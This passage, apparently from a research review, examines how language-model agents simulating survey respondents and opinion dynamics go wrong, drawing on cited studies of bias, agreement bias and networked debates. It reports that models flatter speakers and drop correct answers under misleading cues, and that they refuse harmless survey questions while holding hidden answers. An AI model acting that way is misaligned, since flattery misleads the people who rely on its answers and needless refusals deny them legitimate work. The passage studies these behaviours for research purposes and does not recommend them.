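On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the national average, these hidden answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave when they didn't refuse. That difference is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point survey question, and it could also partly reflect which questions the models refused. Removing the internal signal for refusal provided stronger evidence, because the models then gave the hidden answers.

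Lack of knowledge was a separate problem from suppression. Zahraei and colleagues classed 11 of the 29 questions as cases of suppression and nine as cases in which models answered readily but wrongly, mostly about gender equality. The remaining nine caused little trouble. More text about the region might help with the wrong answers but would do little for the suppressed ones. Rewording the prompt can recover some suppressed answers, since models refused less often when asked how an average Jordanian would respond than when told to imagine being one.

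When a model refuses a question, the simulation is missing that agent's answer. Instruction-trained models refused 24% of the sensitive questions and 12% of the harmless ones. A designer who discards refusals would lose the most agents on the topics where these countries differ most from the West.

### What a model could learn about changing one's mind

Training text could supply confirmation bias in more than one form. It contains many descriptions of biased people, such as those in psychology textbooks and in novels about detectives who ignore clues that don't fit their theory. From these, a model could learn to talk like a biased person when a prompt asks for one. Training text also contains a lot of one-sided argument, such as opinion columns and campaign leaflets. But a column includes only the evidence its author chose to use, not what the author read and dismissed, so a model might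 learn to argue one-sidedly without learning to discount opposing evidence.

Online discussions contain both messages and the replies to them. But readers who disagree with a message may post a rebuttal, while those it persuades may not reply at all. The text would then over-represent people who resist persuasion, and agents built on a model trained on it would be too hard to persuade.

Confirmation bias may also arise without relevant descriptions or arguments in the training text. Once a model has written a guess, the guess is part of the text it is continuing, and a test that fits the guess may be the most likely continuation.

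All of this is conjecture. Nobody seems to have traced confirmation bias to particular documents the way Li and colleagues traced biryani. Doing so for online discussions would require knowing what people who read without posting believed before and after reading them.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two base models once on its own instruction data and once on the other's. Across 32 cognitive biases, models with the same pre-training resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data, so they concluded that pre-training is the main source. Confirmation bias was one of the 32, but its average score in the four combinations was between −0.07 and 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the models hardly showed confirmation bias on this test, the experiment gives almost no information about where it comes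 from.

Post-training more clearly affects a related fault, the tendency to follow misleading cues. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) added such cues to questions that a model could otherwise answer correctly, for example a remark that the user believes the answer is C. Four of the five base models almost never switched to the wrong answer, doing so less than 4% as often as their post-trained versions. The fifth, Qwen 2.5, switched even more often than its post-trained version. This may be because Alibaba had used earlier post-trained models to filter and write some of the model's pre-training text, which would make the effects of the two stages harder to separate.

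In the OLMo-2 family, for which intermediate versions are available, the share of correct answers that a cue overturned rose from 5% to 58% during supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that post-training can make a model more suggestible, but it is mostly not evidence about confirmation bias. A model that drops a correct answer because a user disagrees is being sycophantic, or telling people what they want to hear, whereas a committed partisan would stick to the answer.

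Researchers don't always distinguish confirmation bias from sycophancy. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines a model's confirmation bias as a tendency to amplify the assumptions in a user's prompt, which includes much of sycophancy. Under that definition, a simulated sceptic who gives in to every argument would count as having a strong confirmation bias.

One of Gupta's cues comes closer to confirmation bias. It presents a wrong answer as the model's own earlier answer, and the post-trained OLMo-2 kept that answer about 99% of the time. An agent whose memory contains its own past statements might repeat them in the same way. But the cue tests whether a model keeps an earlier answer, not how it weighs new evidence.

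Post-training can also make a model less biased. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained a model on less one-sided searches, the benefit carried over from number puzzles to a different kind of discovery task. This shows that a model's tendency towards one-sided search can change after pre-training, but it doesn't show where that tendency came from. Prompts can change it too, and researchers sometimes deliberately write the bias into them.

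The table below grades the evidence for each entry point. "Strong" means several studies changed something at that point and saw the distortion change. "Moderate" means one study did so, or the evidence is mainly correlational or disputed. "Weak" means the evidence is indirect, and "conjecture" means nobody seems to have tested the idea. Flattening has its own row because it also affects well-documented groups.

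| Distortion | Pre-training text | Post-training | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation bias | Moderate: models know more about places and cultures that the text mentions often | Moderate: after survey fine-tuning, one model kept 11% of the real spread for Nigeria | Moderate: a name in place of a group label improved most models' answers for Black personas |
| Flattening of groups in general | Weak: base models keep more variety than post-trained ones | Strong: answers narrowed in several model families | Moderate: asking for a whole distribution more than halved the error |
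| Cultural bias | Moderate: models borrow from well-documented cultures when text is scarce | Moderate: Qwen 2.5 moved sharply towards China, but its base model may have had a hidden preference | Strong: naming the country changes which norms a model applies |
| Confirmation bias | Conjecture: one-sided arguments and online rebuttals might supply it | Weak: models follow misleading cues more often, which is closer to sycophancy | Moderate: instructions change how models test their own guesses, but the tests used no personas |

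## Errors that the three categories leave out

Other errors can distort a simulation in the same ways as representation, cultural or confirmation bias. A designer who mistakes such an error for one of these biases may choose the wrong remedy, such as gathering more text about a group that the training data already covers well.

| Error | What the model does | Bias it can be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
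| Agreement bias | Answers "agree" whatever the statement says | Cultural bias, if the statements all express one culture's views |
| Sycophancy | Tells whoever is speaking what they seem to want to hear | Confirmation bias, if an agent hears only from its own side |
| Socially desirable answers | Gives the answer others would approve of instead of the person's own | Representation bias against people with unpopular opinions |
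| Excessive niceness | Makes agents friendlier and less argumentative than people | Unusually weak confirmation bias |
| Pull towards an average persona | Drifts from the assigned persona towards one default character | Representation bias, or cultural bias if the character seems American |
| Recall of a known experiment | Reproduces the published result of a study it recognises | Confirmation bias, if that is what the study found |

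### Agreeing with the statement or the speaker

Agreement bias is easy to mistake for an opinion. Suppose simulated Singaporeans agree more often than real ones that immigration fills important jobs. They may have too favourable a view of immigration, or the model may just tend to agree. Adding unfavourable statements, such as that immigration increases crime, helps to separate the two. If higher scores always mean a more favourable view, then

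error on favourable statements = lean towards immigration + agreement bias
error on unfavourable statements = lean towards immigration − agreement bias

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* put four favourable and four unfavourable statements about immigration to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which played 2,012 real respondents from Singapore. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average error was +0.82 on the favourable statements and +0.19 on the unfavourable ones, which implies a lean of about 0.5 and an agreement bias of about 0.3. When the model answered the whole survey in one request, the errors were +0.70 and −0.06, which implies a lean of about 0.3 and an agreement bias of about 0.4. These estimates are rough because the statements aren't exact opposites, and somebody can believe both that immigrants fill jobs and that they increase crime. Still, a survey with only favourable statements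 would have made the simulated people look much keener on immigration.

A sycophantic answer depends on what the speaker wants to hear rather than on the merits of the statement. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a model to confirm that a restaurant would be better than a film. The model may well agree, and agree again if the user swaps the two. In a simulation, the speaker is often another agent.

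A sycophantic agent can look like a committed partisan. For example, a partisan and a sycophant might both start at +0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1. The partisan moves 40% of the way towards messages from its own side and 10% of the way towards opposing ones, while the sycophant moves 40% of the way towards every message. After two messages at +1, both are at +0.82. A single message at −1 then moves the partisan to +0.64 and the sycophant to +0.09. In a network where agents mostly hear from others like themselves, an opposing message may never arrive, and the partisan and sycophant would then behave identically.

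### Answers that others would approve of

People also give socially desirable answers, for example by telling an interviewer that they voted when they didn't. A simulation of survey answers should include some of this bias, while a simulation of what people do in private should not. Anthis and colleagues point out that the bias contaminates the human data researchers use to check and improve their simulations.

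Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested whether models give socially approved answers more often than people do. They used the method from *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun and colleagues, 2024), which draws each persona's traits at random from a survey's percentages. They took the percentages from the 2020 American National Election Studies, with 5,441 respondents, and gave each persona eight traits, including race, age, party and church attendance. Three post-trained models answered ten questions, nine of which had an answer that the researchers judged more socially approved.

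One question asked whether growing racial diversity makes the United States a better or worse place to live, or makes no difference. The approved answer was "better". For questions like this,

desirability gap = (share of simulated people giving the approved answer) − (share of real people giving it)

For questions with an ordered scale, the gap compares average positions on the scale. The average gap was 0.224 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.117 for Llama-3.1-70B. On racial diversity, GPT-4.1-mini's gap was 0.429, so its simulated people said "better" about 43 percentage points more often than real respondents did.

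These gaps are hard to interpret, mainly because the approved answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions. A model biased toward left-wing answers would produce much the same gaps as one biased toward approved answers. Two questions distinguish these biases better, because left-wing and right-wing people answered them almost the same way in the human data. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was 0.301 on the question about drug addiction but −0.048 on the one about gender roles.

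Chapala and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing the gap. They averaged its absolute size, so that positive and negative gaps could not cancel out. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of asking the model directly, reduced the average from 0.314 to 0.250 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.198 to 0.155 for GPT-4.1-mini, but had no reliable effect on Llama-3.1-70B. Adding a promise that nobody would judge the answers, which is common in surveys of people, increased GPT-4.1-mini's average gap by 0.065. The researchers also reversed the wording of six questions, which might have exposed agreement bias, but the results were erratic and at least one reversal probably changed the question's meaning.

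The experiment can't show whether the third-person wording made the model less sensitive to evaluation, made it less sycophantic, or led it to predict a person's answer instead of playing the person. Chapala and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may give a safe answer because of pressure towards approved opinions, too little information about the group, stereotypes about it, or a combination of these, and that the prompt alone cannot separate these causes. If simulated conservatives sound too moderate, a designer can't tell from their answers whether the model has too little information about conservatives or has enough but gives safer answers.

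Models that give socially desirable answers can also leave out prejudice that a simulation ought to reproduce. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine being a landlord and rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to invite various applicants to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men who weren't trans. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B rated trans women 0.18 points lower, but the post-trained version rated them 0.05 points higher. Post-training doesn't explain every case, since both the base and post-trained versions of Mistral-7B favoured trans women.

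These models still showed prejudice on another test, where the text did not answer the questions. When they gave an answer, they tended to choose the stereotyped one. Weeber and colleagues suggest that explicit words such as "trans" trigger approved answers, though they did not test this mechanism directly. A simulated housing market built on such a model could show little discrimination even if the model had learned how landlords discriminate.

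### Societies without arguments

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, looked for similar behaviour in conversation. They used eight models to run 4,400 group chats, each with 2 to 32 agents. Each agent had a social role and took turns adding two or three sentences on a topic, such as whether national security requires government surveillance.

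Compared with people in two collections of human chats, the agents were more positive, used fewer words of disagreement and repeated each other more. The words introduced in the first few messages also influenced the rest of the conversation more strongly. In a test with Llama 3.1, chats among more than five agents became more positive as the group grew. The two reasoning models were less positive than the others, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, was no more positive than the people in one of the collections.

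If nobody objects to anything, agents can reach a consensus without weighing any evidence. A designer might then conclude that the agents have too little confirmation bias, when they have only avoided an argument. The human chats are an imperfect comparison because they were between pairs of paid strangers, who talked about their assigned characters or shared reading material. More than half of the agents' topics were debate questions, on which real people would probably have been less friendly, so the study may understate the problem.

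Bian and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the niceness. In two large collections of rated answers that developers use for post-training, highly rated answers were more positive than low-rated ones. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

They also count skewed occupations as part of the same idealised picture, but those look more like representation bias. When the models invented their own roles, between 27% and 62% of the characters were professionals, such as engineers and teachers, compared with 10% of the world's workers. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations made up 40% of real workers but at most 6% of the characters. Books have a similar skew, with 52% of occupation mentions referring to professionals and under 2% to farm and elementary workers. A designer can correct the mix of occupations by drawing personas from employment statistics,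 but this won't make the agents argue with each other.

### Default characters and familiar experiments

A model may also drift from the persona towards a default character, the one that gives the model prior when there is no persona. If k is the strength of the pull, between 0 and 1, then

simulated answer = (1 − k) × (the person's real answer) + k × (the default answer)

Suppose k is 0.5, so that each simulated answer lands halfway between the person's real answer and the default, and the default is +1 on a scale from −2 to +2. A student whose real answer is +2 is simulated as +1.5, and a farmer whose real answer is −2 is simulated as −0.5. The pull is equally strong for both, but the farmer's error is three times as large because the farmer's real answer is further from the default. This difference can be mistaken for representation bias.

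Chapala and colleagues found signs of such a pull in GPT-4.1-mini. Of the eight traits in its personas, only party and ideology made simulated subgroups substantially resemble the matching human ones. Personas that differ only in age or church attendance may therefore be much the same character with different labels. However, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models exaggerated differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, so the pull can't be equally strong for every trait.

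"Average persona" is also a slightly misleading name, because the default character can be more extreme than the average person. In the Singapore study, every simulated respondent said benefits fraud was never justifiable, a score of 1 out of 10, while real Singaporeans averaged 2.51.

Recall of a known experiment is different because it depends on the model recognising the situation. Suppose a designer repeats the 1979 death-penalty experiment with simulated supporters and opponents, and both sides become more convinced of their original views. The agents may have confirmation bias, or the model's training data may have described the experiment and the model may be reproducing its result. A new topic with unfamiliar evidence would be a better test. The risk is realistic, since models in Zhou and colleagues' review could identify the purpose of about half of the studies from their instructions,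 although this doesn't prove that they copied the results.

### The case for "machine bias"

In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) report that models show a strong bias and little variety on each topic, and that the bias varies randomly from one topic to the next. They reject the idea that a model's errors come from siding with a social group.

Their argument is strongest as a challenge to how researchers look for social bias. Suppose a model gives nearly the same answer to a question every time, and that answer has nothing to do with any group's views. Some group will still be closest to it, so a researcher who studies one topic will always find a group that the model seems to favour. It might be rural men on gun control and students on taxes. With ten groups, each equally likely to be closest, the same one would be closest on three unrelated questions only 1% of the time. Social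 bias should show up as a lean towards the same group across many questions. If there is no such lean, adding text about neglected groups won't remove the errors, and a correction that works for one question may make the answers to another worse.

*Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) supports the claim that models can't replace survey respondents. It compared six models with survey data from Britain, Argentina, the United States and China on 15 questions. The models' averages differed significantly from the human average in 94% of comparisons. The average of two randomly chosen people was closer to the true figure than the models' answers 61% of the time, and with 16 people this rose to more than 86%. These results show that the errors are large, but they don't show whether the errors favour a group. The paper calls the biases both "systematic" and "unpredictable".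 Both descriptions can be true if a model makes the same error each time it answers one question but errs in a different direction on the next question.

The Singapore results fit this description. On average, GPT-5.4's simulated people showed only 24% of the real spread of opinion, and their errors went in both directions. They were more accepting of divorce than real Singaporeans (6.02 against 4.14 on the ten-point scale) but less accepting of suicide (1.77 against 2.42). Errors can also depend on the model. When Weeber and colleagues asked models to judge job applicants, Llama and Mistral models favoured African Americans, while Qwen models slightly favoured White applicants.

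Even so, the Singapore errors don't look random. The simulated people were more tolerant than real ones of divorce, homosexuality and sex outside marriage, and stricter about theft, bribery and violence. A careful assistant might well give such answers. Errors can therefore change direction from question to question and match no particular real group, yet still have a common cause.

Other evidence shows leanings that persist across questions. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine of their models matched older people and frequent churchgoers poorly, and Nguyen and Ahmad found that all ten models they placed on the cultural map fell in its self-expression half. GPT-4.1-mini leaned towards the approved answer on eight of Chapala and colleagues' nine questions. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, but nine questions on sensitive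 topics are not a random sample.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the machine-bias argument. An error on one question is a poor guide to which people a model's answers favour, but some leanings persist across many questions. Even these may not be social bias, because a tendency to give approved answers can look like a bias towards the people who hold those views.

### Five challenges instead of three biases

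Anthis and colleagues instead divide the problems into diversity, bias, sycophancy, alienness and generalisation. Their example of low diversity is a game in which players choose a number from 11 to 20. They receive that many points, plus another 20 if their number is exactly one below their opponent's. Models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more and had a median of 17.

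On this list, bias means systematic inaccuracy about particular groups. Accurately reproducing the prejudices of real people is therefore not bias. Well-meant corrections can be, such as a model's assumption that half of all chief executives are women. Anthis and colleagues put the male share of Fortune 500 executives at 90% in 2024, so that assumption would make a simulation of business leaders less accurate.

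Alienness means getting human-looking results by a process unlike a human's. For example, models can reproduce broad patterns in personality tests but get the individual questions wrong. Generalisation is the challenge of staying accurate with new measures, populations or situations. A model that relies on recalling published results would fail to do this.

| What a designer notices | Under the three biases | Under the five challenges |
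|---|---|---|
| The model is less accurate about people it has read little about | Representation bias | Bias |
| The model applies American norms to Jordanians | Cultural bias | Bias |
| Members of every group answer too much alike | No clear place | Diversity |
| Committed sceptics give in to whoever is speaking | Too little confirmation bias | Sycophancy |
| Partisans dismiss contrary evidence more than real ones do | Too much confirmation bias | No clear place |
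| Averages are right, but the links between answers are wrong | No clear place | Alienness |
| The model reproduces famous experiments but fails on new ones | No clear place | Generalisation |

The list of five is better for checking a silicon sample, where the main dangers are uniform answers and false confidence from familiar tests. It is less useful for a simulation in which agents persuade each other, because it has no category for errors in how they weigh evidence. It also groups cultural bias with representation bias, although naming a country may fix cultural bias and do little for representation bias.

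Both lists mix symptoms with causes. Sycophancy may cause agents to change their minds too easily, while low diversity is a symptom that could result from post-training, a strong default character or socially desirable answers. A designer who finds low diversity still has to work out which of these to fix.

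## Effects on the simulated spread of ideas

When agents talk to each other, small errors in their individual answers can add up to a wrong picture of how an idea spreads. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) lists three ways a discussion can end: consensus, where everyone holds the same view; polarisation, where opinions gather around two opposing poles; and fragmentation, where opinions form more than two clusters. Misinformation researchers also measure the reach of a false claim, meaning how many agents believe it or pass it on.

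Each of the three biases could change these outcomes.

| Bias | Possible effect on the spread of ideas |
|---|---|
| Representation bias | If the model plays a sceptical group as too moderate, too few agents resist a new idea and consensus comes too easily |
| Cultural bias | If agents from every country trust the same authorities, a claim that would divide a real population gets the same reception everywhere |
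| Confirmation bias | Too little of it lets opposing camps merge, and too much keeps them apart or confines a claim to the people it suits |

The model prior could instead explain many of the same results. If every agent drifts towards the opinion the model gives without a persona, the agents will end up agreeing even if none of them persuades another.

### Drifting towards the facts

Chuang and colleagues used two measures in their 2023 simulation of ten GPT-3.5 agents:

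bias = average of the final opinions
diversity = standard deviation of the final opinions

"Bias" here means only the group's average position on the scale from −2 to +2. The agents started evenly spread, with a bias of 0 and a diversity of 1.49. Five agents at −1 and five at +2 would have nearly the same diversity, 1.58, so diversity alone doesn't distinguish polarisation from fragmentation.

The agents discussed 15 topics from science, history and common sense, each with an accepted answer. Each topic had a true version and a false one. For example, the two versions of one topic were that global warming is real and that it is a conspiracy. In some runs, the prompt also included an instruction to show weak or strong confirmation bias. The figures below are averages over the topics after 100 steps, for agents that kept a full record of their exchanges.

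| Instruction | Bias, false claims | Diversity, false claims | Bias, true claims | Diversity, true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak confirmation bias | −0.96 | 0.87 | +0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong confirmation bias | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without the instruction, the agents rejected the false claims firmly and accepted the true ones less firmly. Separating lean from agreement bias as in the Singapore survey gives a lean towards the facts of about 0.9 and a tendency to disagree of about 0.4. Chuang and colleagues suspect that developers train models to refute false statements more than to endorse true ones. The wording may also have contributed, since every claim began with "Theory XYZ claims that", which could make any statement sound doubtful. Results were similar with GPT-4, with the model Vicuna and with a group of 20 agents.

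### Whether the prompt ordered the result

Chuang and colleagues interpret the rise in diversity as replicating older models, in which an equation for confirmation bias splits a population into clusters. But the agents started with a diversity of 1.49, and on false claims the strong instruction left them at 1.24. The instruction mostly preserved disagreement that was already there. The largest figure, 1.65, was only a modest increase from the start, and it came from discussions of true claims among agents that kept only a summary of their experience.

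The strong instruction told agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs and to "completely dismiss" the rest. An agent that obeyed would never change sides, so a final spread of beliefs close to the starting one follows almost directly from the prompt. Like the fake-news simulation, this one had no human comparison group to show whether the prompt reproduced a human mechanism.

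The agents didn't fully obey the explicit order to dismiss everything that contradicted their beliefs. If they had, their average should have stayed near 0, but on false claims it fell to −0.90, so they were evidently still drawn towards the facts.

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, tested a similar instruction on five newer models, measuring how much of the initial gap between two groups of agents remained after discussion. Between 38% and 55% of the gap remained without the instruction, compared with 102% to 109% with it, so the instructed groups stayed roughly where they started, only slightly further apart.

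Simple updating rules predict this kind of freeze. In the earlier example with weights of 0.4 and 0.1, the two agents moved apart because an outside source kept sending them messages at +1 and −1. When agents hear only each other and each moves part of the way towards what it hears, no agent can become more extreme than the group's most extreme starting opinion. A closed group that does not become more extreme may therefore still have strong confirmation bias.

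### Drifting towards the model's own view

The topics in the 2023 simulation all had accepted answers, so its agents might have been responding to good evidence. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) used topics that divide Americans politically: gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a "Default" agent, whose only persona was "You are an American", debated how serious each problem was. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different personas and repeatedly asked the agents for a rating from 0 to 10.

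The Default agent's rating hardly changed, while both partisans moved towards it. On every topic except immigration, the Default agent started closer to the Democrat, so the Republican moved further. The partisans moved in the same direction when the Default agent took no part. Pairs of Republicans and pairs of Democrats also became more moderate. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England, where discussion among like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters increased polarisation.

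The researchers then changed the model's own political leaning through fine-tuning. They had a partisan agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each and trained Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. Training on Republican answers reduced the Default agent's final rating of racism from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 0.4, depending on the training method. In new debates with the original personas, the partisans' ratings shifted in the same direction. This is good causal evidence that the agents' positions depend on the model's leaning. It doesn't show that conversation moves agents toward that leaning, because the training may have changed how the model played every character from the start.

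The drift also appears on topics where neither side is backed by the facts or by a political party. In 150 runs for *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents who began mostly opposed to bitcoin tended to stay opposed, while those who began mostly in favour could turn against it. On veganism, the agents leaned in favour.

A consensus can also form without the model prior, if agents simply average their opinions. Yang distinguishes the two by running the same discussion from different starting points:

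final average = (1 − k) × (starting average) + k × (model prior)

If k is 0, the group ends at its own starting average, and if k is 1, it ends at the model prior wherever it started. For example, if a group starts at an average of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the model prior is 0, the group ends at 60 when k is 0 and at 0 when k is 1.

On four debatable topics, including remote work and nuclear power, groups of agents run on four models ended within about 1.5 points of their starting average. On whether the Earth is flat, agents run on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ended about 46 points below their starting average and DeepSeek's about 18 points below, while Gemini's did not move. Yang concludes that the 2023 result mixed two processes: groups average their opinions on debatable claims but follow the model prior on settled ones. The warning seems right, but the bitcoin and veganism results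 suggest that topics divide less clearly into debatable and settled.

### What changes only when agents talk

An agent may also change its answer just because it is asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested this with five identical GPT-4o agents, using 1,040 exam questions on which they disagreed. Each agent reconsidered its answer alone, after seeing only the others' answers, or after seeing their reasoning as well. When agents reconsidered alone, only 3,277 of the 5,200 agent–question pairs were stable, so about 37% of the answers changed without any social influence. The share would probably be lower for firm opinions, because questions that divide identical agents are ones the model is unsure about.

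In November 2026, *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) applied the same idea to a policy debate. Ten agents discussed government subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a statement, received the others' statements and answered six survey items. Half of the items favoured subsidies and half opposed them, so an agent that agreed with everything would score 0 on the scale from −1 to +1. In the no-interaction baseline, the agents wrote no statements but answered the survey 20 times and remembered their own answers.

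In one version, five agents firmly supported subsidies and five firmly opposed them. Every agent stayed on its assigned side without discussion, but when the agents discussed the issue, the outcome depended on the model. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the final opinions.

| Model | Spread without discussion | Spread with discussion | Agents still on their own side after discussion |
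|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call this loss of an assigned position during discussion "alignment drift". A fifth of the Claude Opus 5 agents switched sides, and another fifth apparently ended exactly in the middle. Discussion accounts for only about half of the movement. The Claude Opus 5 agents moved an average of 0.51 with discussion and 0.26 without it, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents moved 0.33 and 0.16. The other half could come from the model prior or a general preference for moderate answers.

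The other half looks like sycophancy or too little confirmation bias. Yang's results are some evidence against sycophancy, because agents moved about as far towards an impersonal number as towards another agent's opinion. But the agents were responding to numbers, and they may react differently to a written argument. The evenly split panel also makes it hard to tell whether agents average each other's opinions or drift towards a moderate model prior, since either would leave them near the middle. Starting with eight supporters and two opponents would help to separate these explanations.

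When the personas were less committed, opinions started with a spread of 0.47. Among the Claude Opus 5 agents, the spread fell to 0.14 in the baseline without discussion and to 0.16 with discussion, so their consensus cannot be attributed to persuasion. Among the GPT-4.1 agents, it rose to 0.60 without discussion but fell to 0.34 with it, so comparing only the opinions before and after discussion would understate the effect of discussion.

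Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also tried to make the agents polarise. None of the populations polarised under a strong version of biased assimilation, which means accepting agreeable evidence more readily than disagreeable evidence. None polarised when every agent started neutral, either. Labelling the agents as members of opposing groups raised the GPT-4.1 spread to 0.58, which the researchers describe as outright polarisation. But those agents reached 0.60 without any discussion, so the labels may only have stopped the conversation from moderating them.

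GPT-4.1 agents showed one sign of confirmation bias that was not written into the prompt. When they could choose whom to listen to, they ignored peers whose opinions were, on average, 0.49 further from their own than those of the peers they kept. The final spread of opinions was 0.44, compared with 0.34 when every agent heard all the others. GPT-5.6 Sol agents showed no such preference.

The best human data for judging which model behaves most like people come from *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 697 four-person discussions among 2,788 people in the United States. Participants gave a private opinion, talked to each of the other three in turn, and then gave a private opinion again. Language-model agents with the same demographic traits and starting opinions converged much more strongly than the people did. Fine-tuning three models on the human conversations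 reduced this excess convergence but didn't remove it. The discussions lasted less than half an hour, so they are a poor guide to how opinions change over months.

### When a group agrees on something false

A model's prior doesn't always favour the truth. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (October 2026), Dhayalkar tested eight small open models on 45 claims, a third of them popular falsehoods, such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory. Dhayalkar gave each model a starting belief between 0 and 1, showed it a peer's belief and recorded its updated belief, then used the 73,080 measurements as a lookup table for simulations of 10,000 agents.

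If each round of exchanges raises the group's average belief by a small amount b, then

average after T rounds = starting average + T × b

until the average reaches 1. With b = 0.02, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 30 rounds. Populations of four of the eight models ended up believing the false claims. With the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an exchange raised the average belief by 0.23 for true claims and 0.25 for false ones. A model that becomes surer of true and false claims alike is showing agreement bias rather than a mistaken opinion about goldfish.

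The results for two of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, are harder to explain. Exchanges slightly lowered belief in false claims on average, yet groups of 12 real agents still finished at 0.73 and 0.79. An average over all possible pairs of beliefs evidently doesn't predict where a particular group will end up. Model size doesn't explain the pattern either, because the smaller Qwen2.5-3B rejected the false claims. Wording also mattered, as Qwen2.5-3B agents on identical networks ended at an average of 0.30 when messages were assertive and 0.61 when they were hedged.

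The network's shape made little difference. In the groups of 12, changing who could talk to whom moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In the large simulations, the network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in the final average.

That last result is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. In the classical averaging model, connections determine how quickly a group agrees, but if influence is balanced, the group ends at its starting average on any network. For several of these language models, the starting average also hardly affected the outcome, which is a greater departure from the classical model.

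Networks can matter more when they separate agents who disagree. Cau and colleagues gave 100 agents opposing views on whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. They varied homophily from none, where agents talked only to the other side, to complete, where they talked only to their own. With Llama 3.2 3B, opinions shifted quickly towards "agree" when homophily was low, while complete homophily slowed the change and left several opinions in place. With Gemma 3 4B, opinions barely moved on any network until the researchers told the agents what their neighbours thought. With that information, homophily affected the results for both models.

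Even here, the model's own tendencies affected the outcome. When only ten of the 100 Llama agents started out agreeing and agents interacted only with those who held the opposite view, "agree" still became the most common answer. Since the puzzle has no settled answer, this could come from agreement bias or from the model's prior leaning on questions about ships.

### Believing a claim and passing it on

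How far a false claim spreads depends on sharing as well as belief, and people also share claims they don't believe. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) had models play respondents to three surveys about misinformation: 486 Americans on health, 377 on climate change and 708 South Koreans on pandemic politics. Each persona described the respondent's attitudes and the people they talked to.

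| Survey | Correlation between belief and sharing, real people | Correlation between belief and sharing, simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Such a tight link between belief and sharing could mislead anyone using a simulation to test a fact-check. Suppose 100 people see a false claim and 20 believe it. If half of the believers and a tenth of the others share it, 18 people share it in total. A fact-check that halves the number of believers reduces this to 14, a drop of 22%. If only believers share, the same fact-check reduces sharing from 10 to 5, a drop of 50%, so it looks more than twice as effective.

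The personas' traits also predicted the simulated answers far too well. The same traits explained 4% to 23% of the variation in real people's answers, but 58% to 87% in the simulated ones. Choi and colleagues averaged each persona's answers over several models, which may account for part of this gap because averaging removes random variation that single human answers still contain. The averaging could also have strengthened the correlations in the table.

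Representation bias doesn't as easily explain which traits mattered. For real people, both attitudes and personal networks helped to predict the answers. For simulated people, leaving out the network information made almost no difference. Choi and colleagues found that training text often links misinformation to traits such as trust in science, though they describe this search as exploratory. If this pattern in the text caused the error, then text about a social influence is scarce, rather than text about a group, and the error falls outside representation bias as defined here.

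Repetition can spread a claim too, because people tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer (the illusory truth effect). *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether agents do the same. Each agent scrolled through five short news feeds, and one statement appeared in all five. The agent then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Agents rated truth, importance, interest or sentiment in separate runs, to check whether repetition raised belief in particular or every kind of rating.

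| Model | Effect of repetition on truth rating | Effect of repetition on importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

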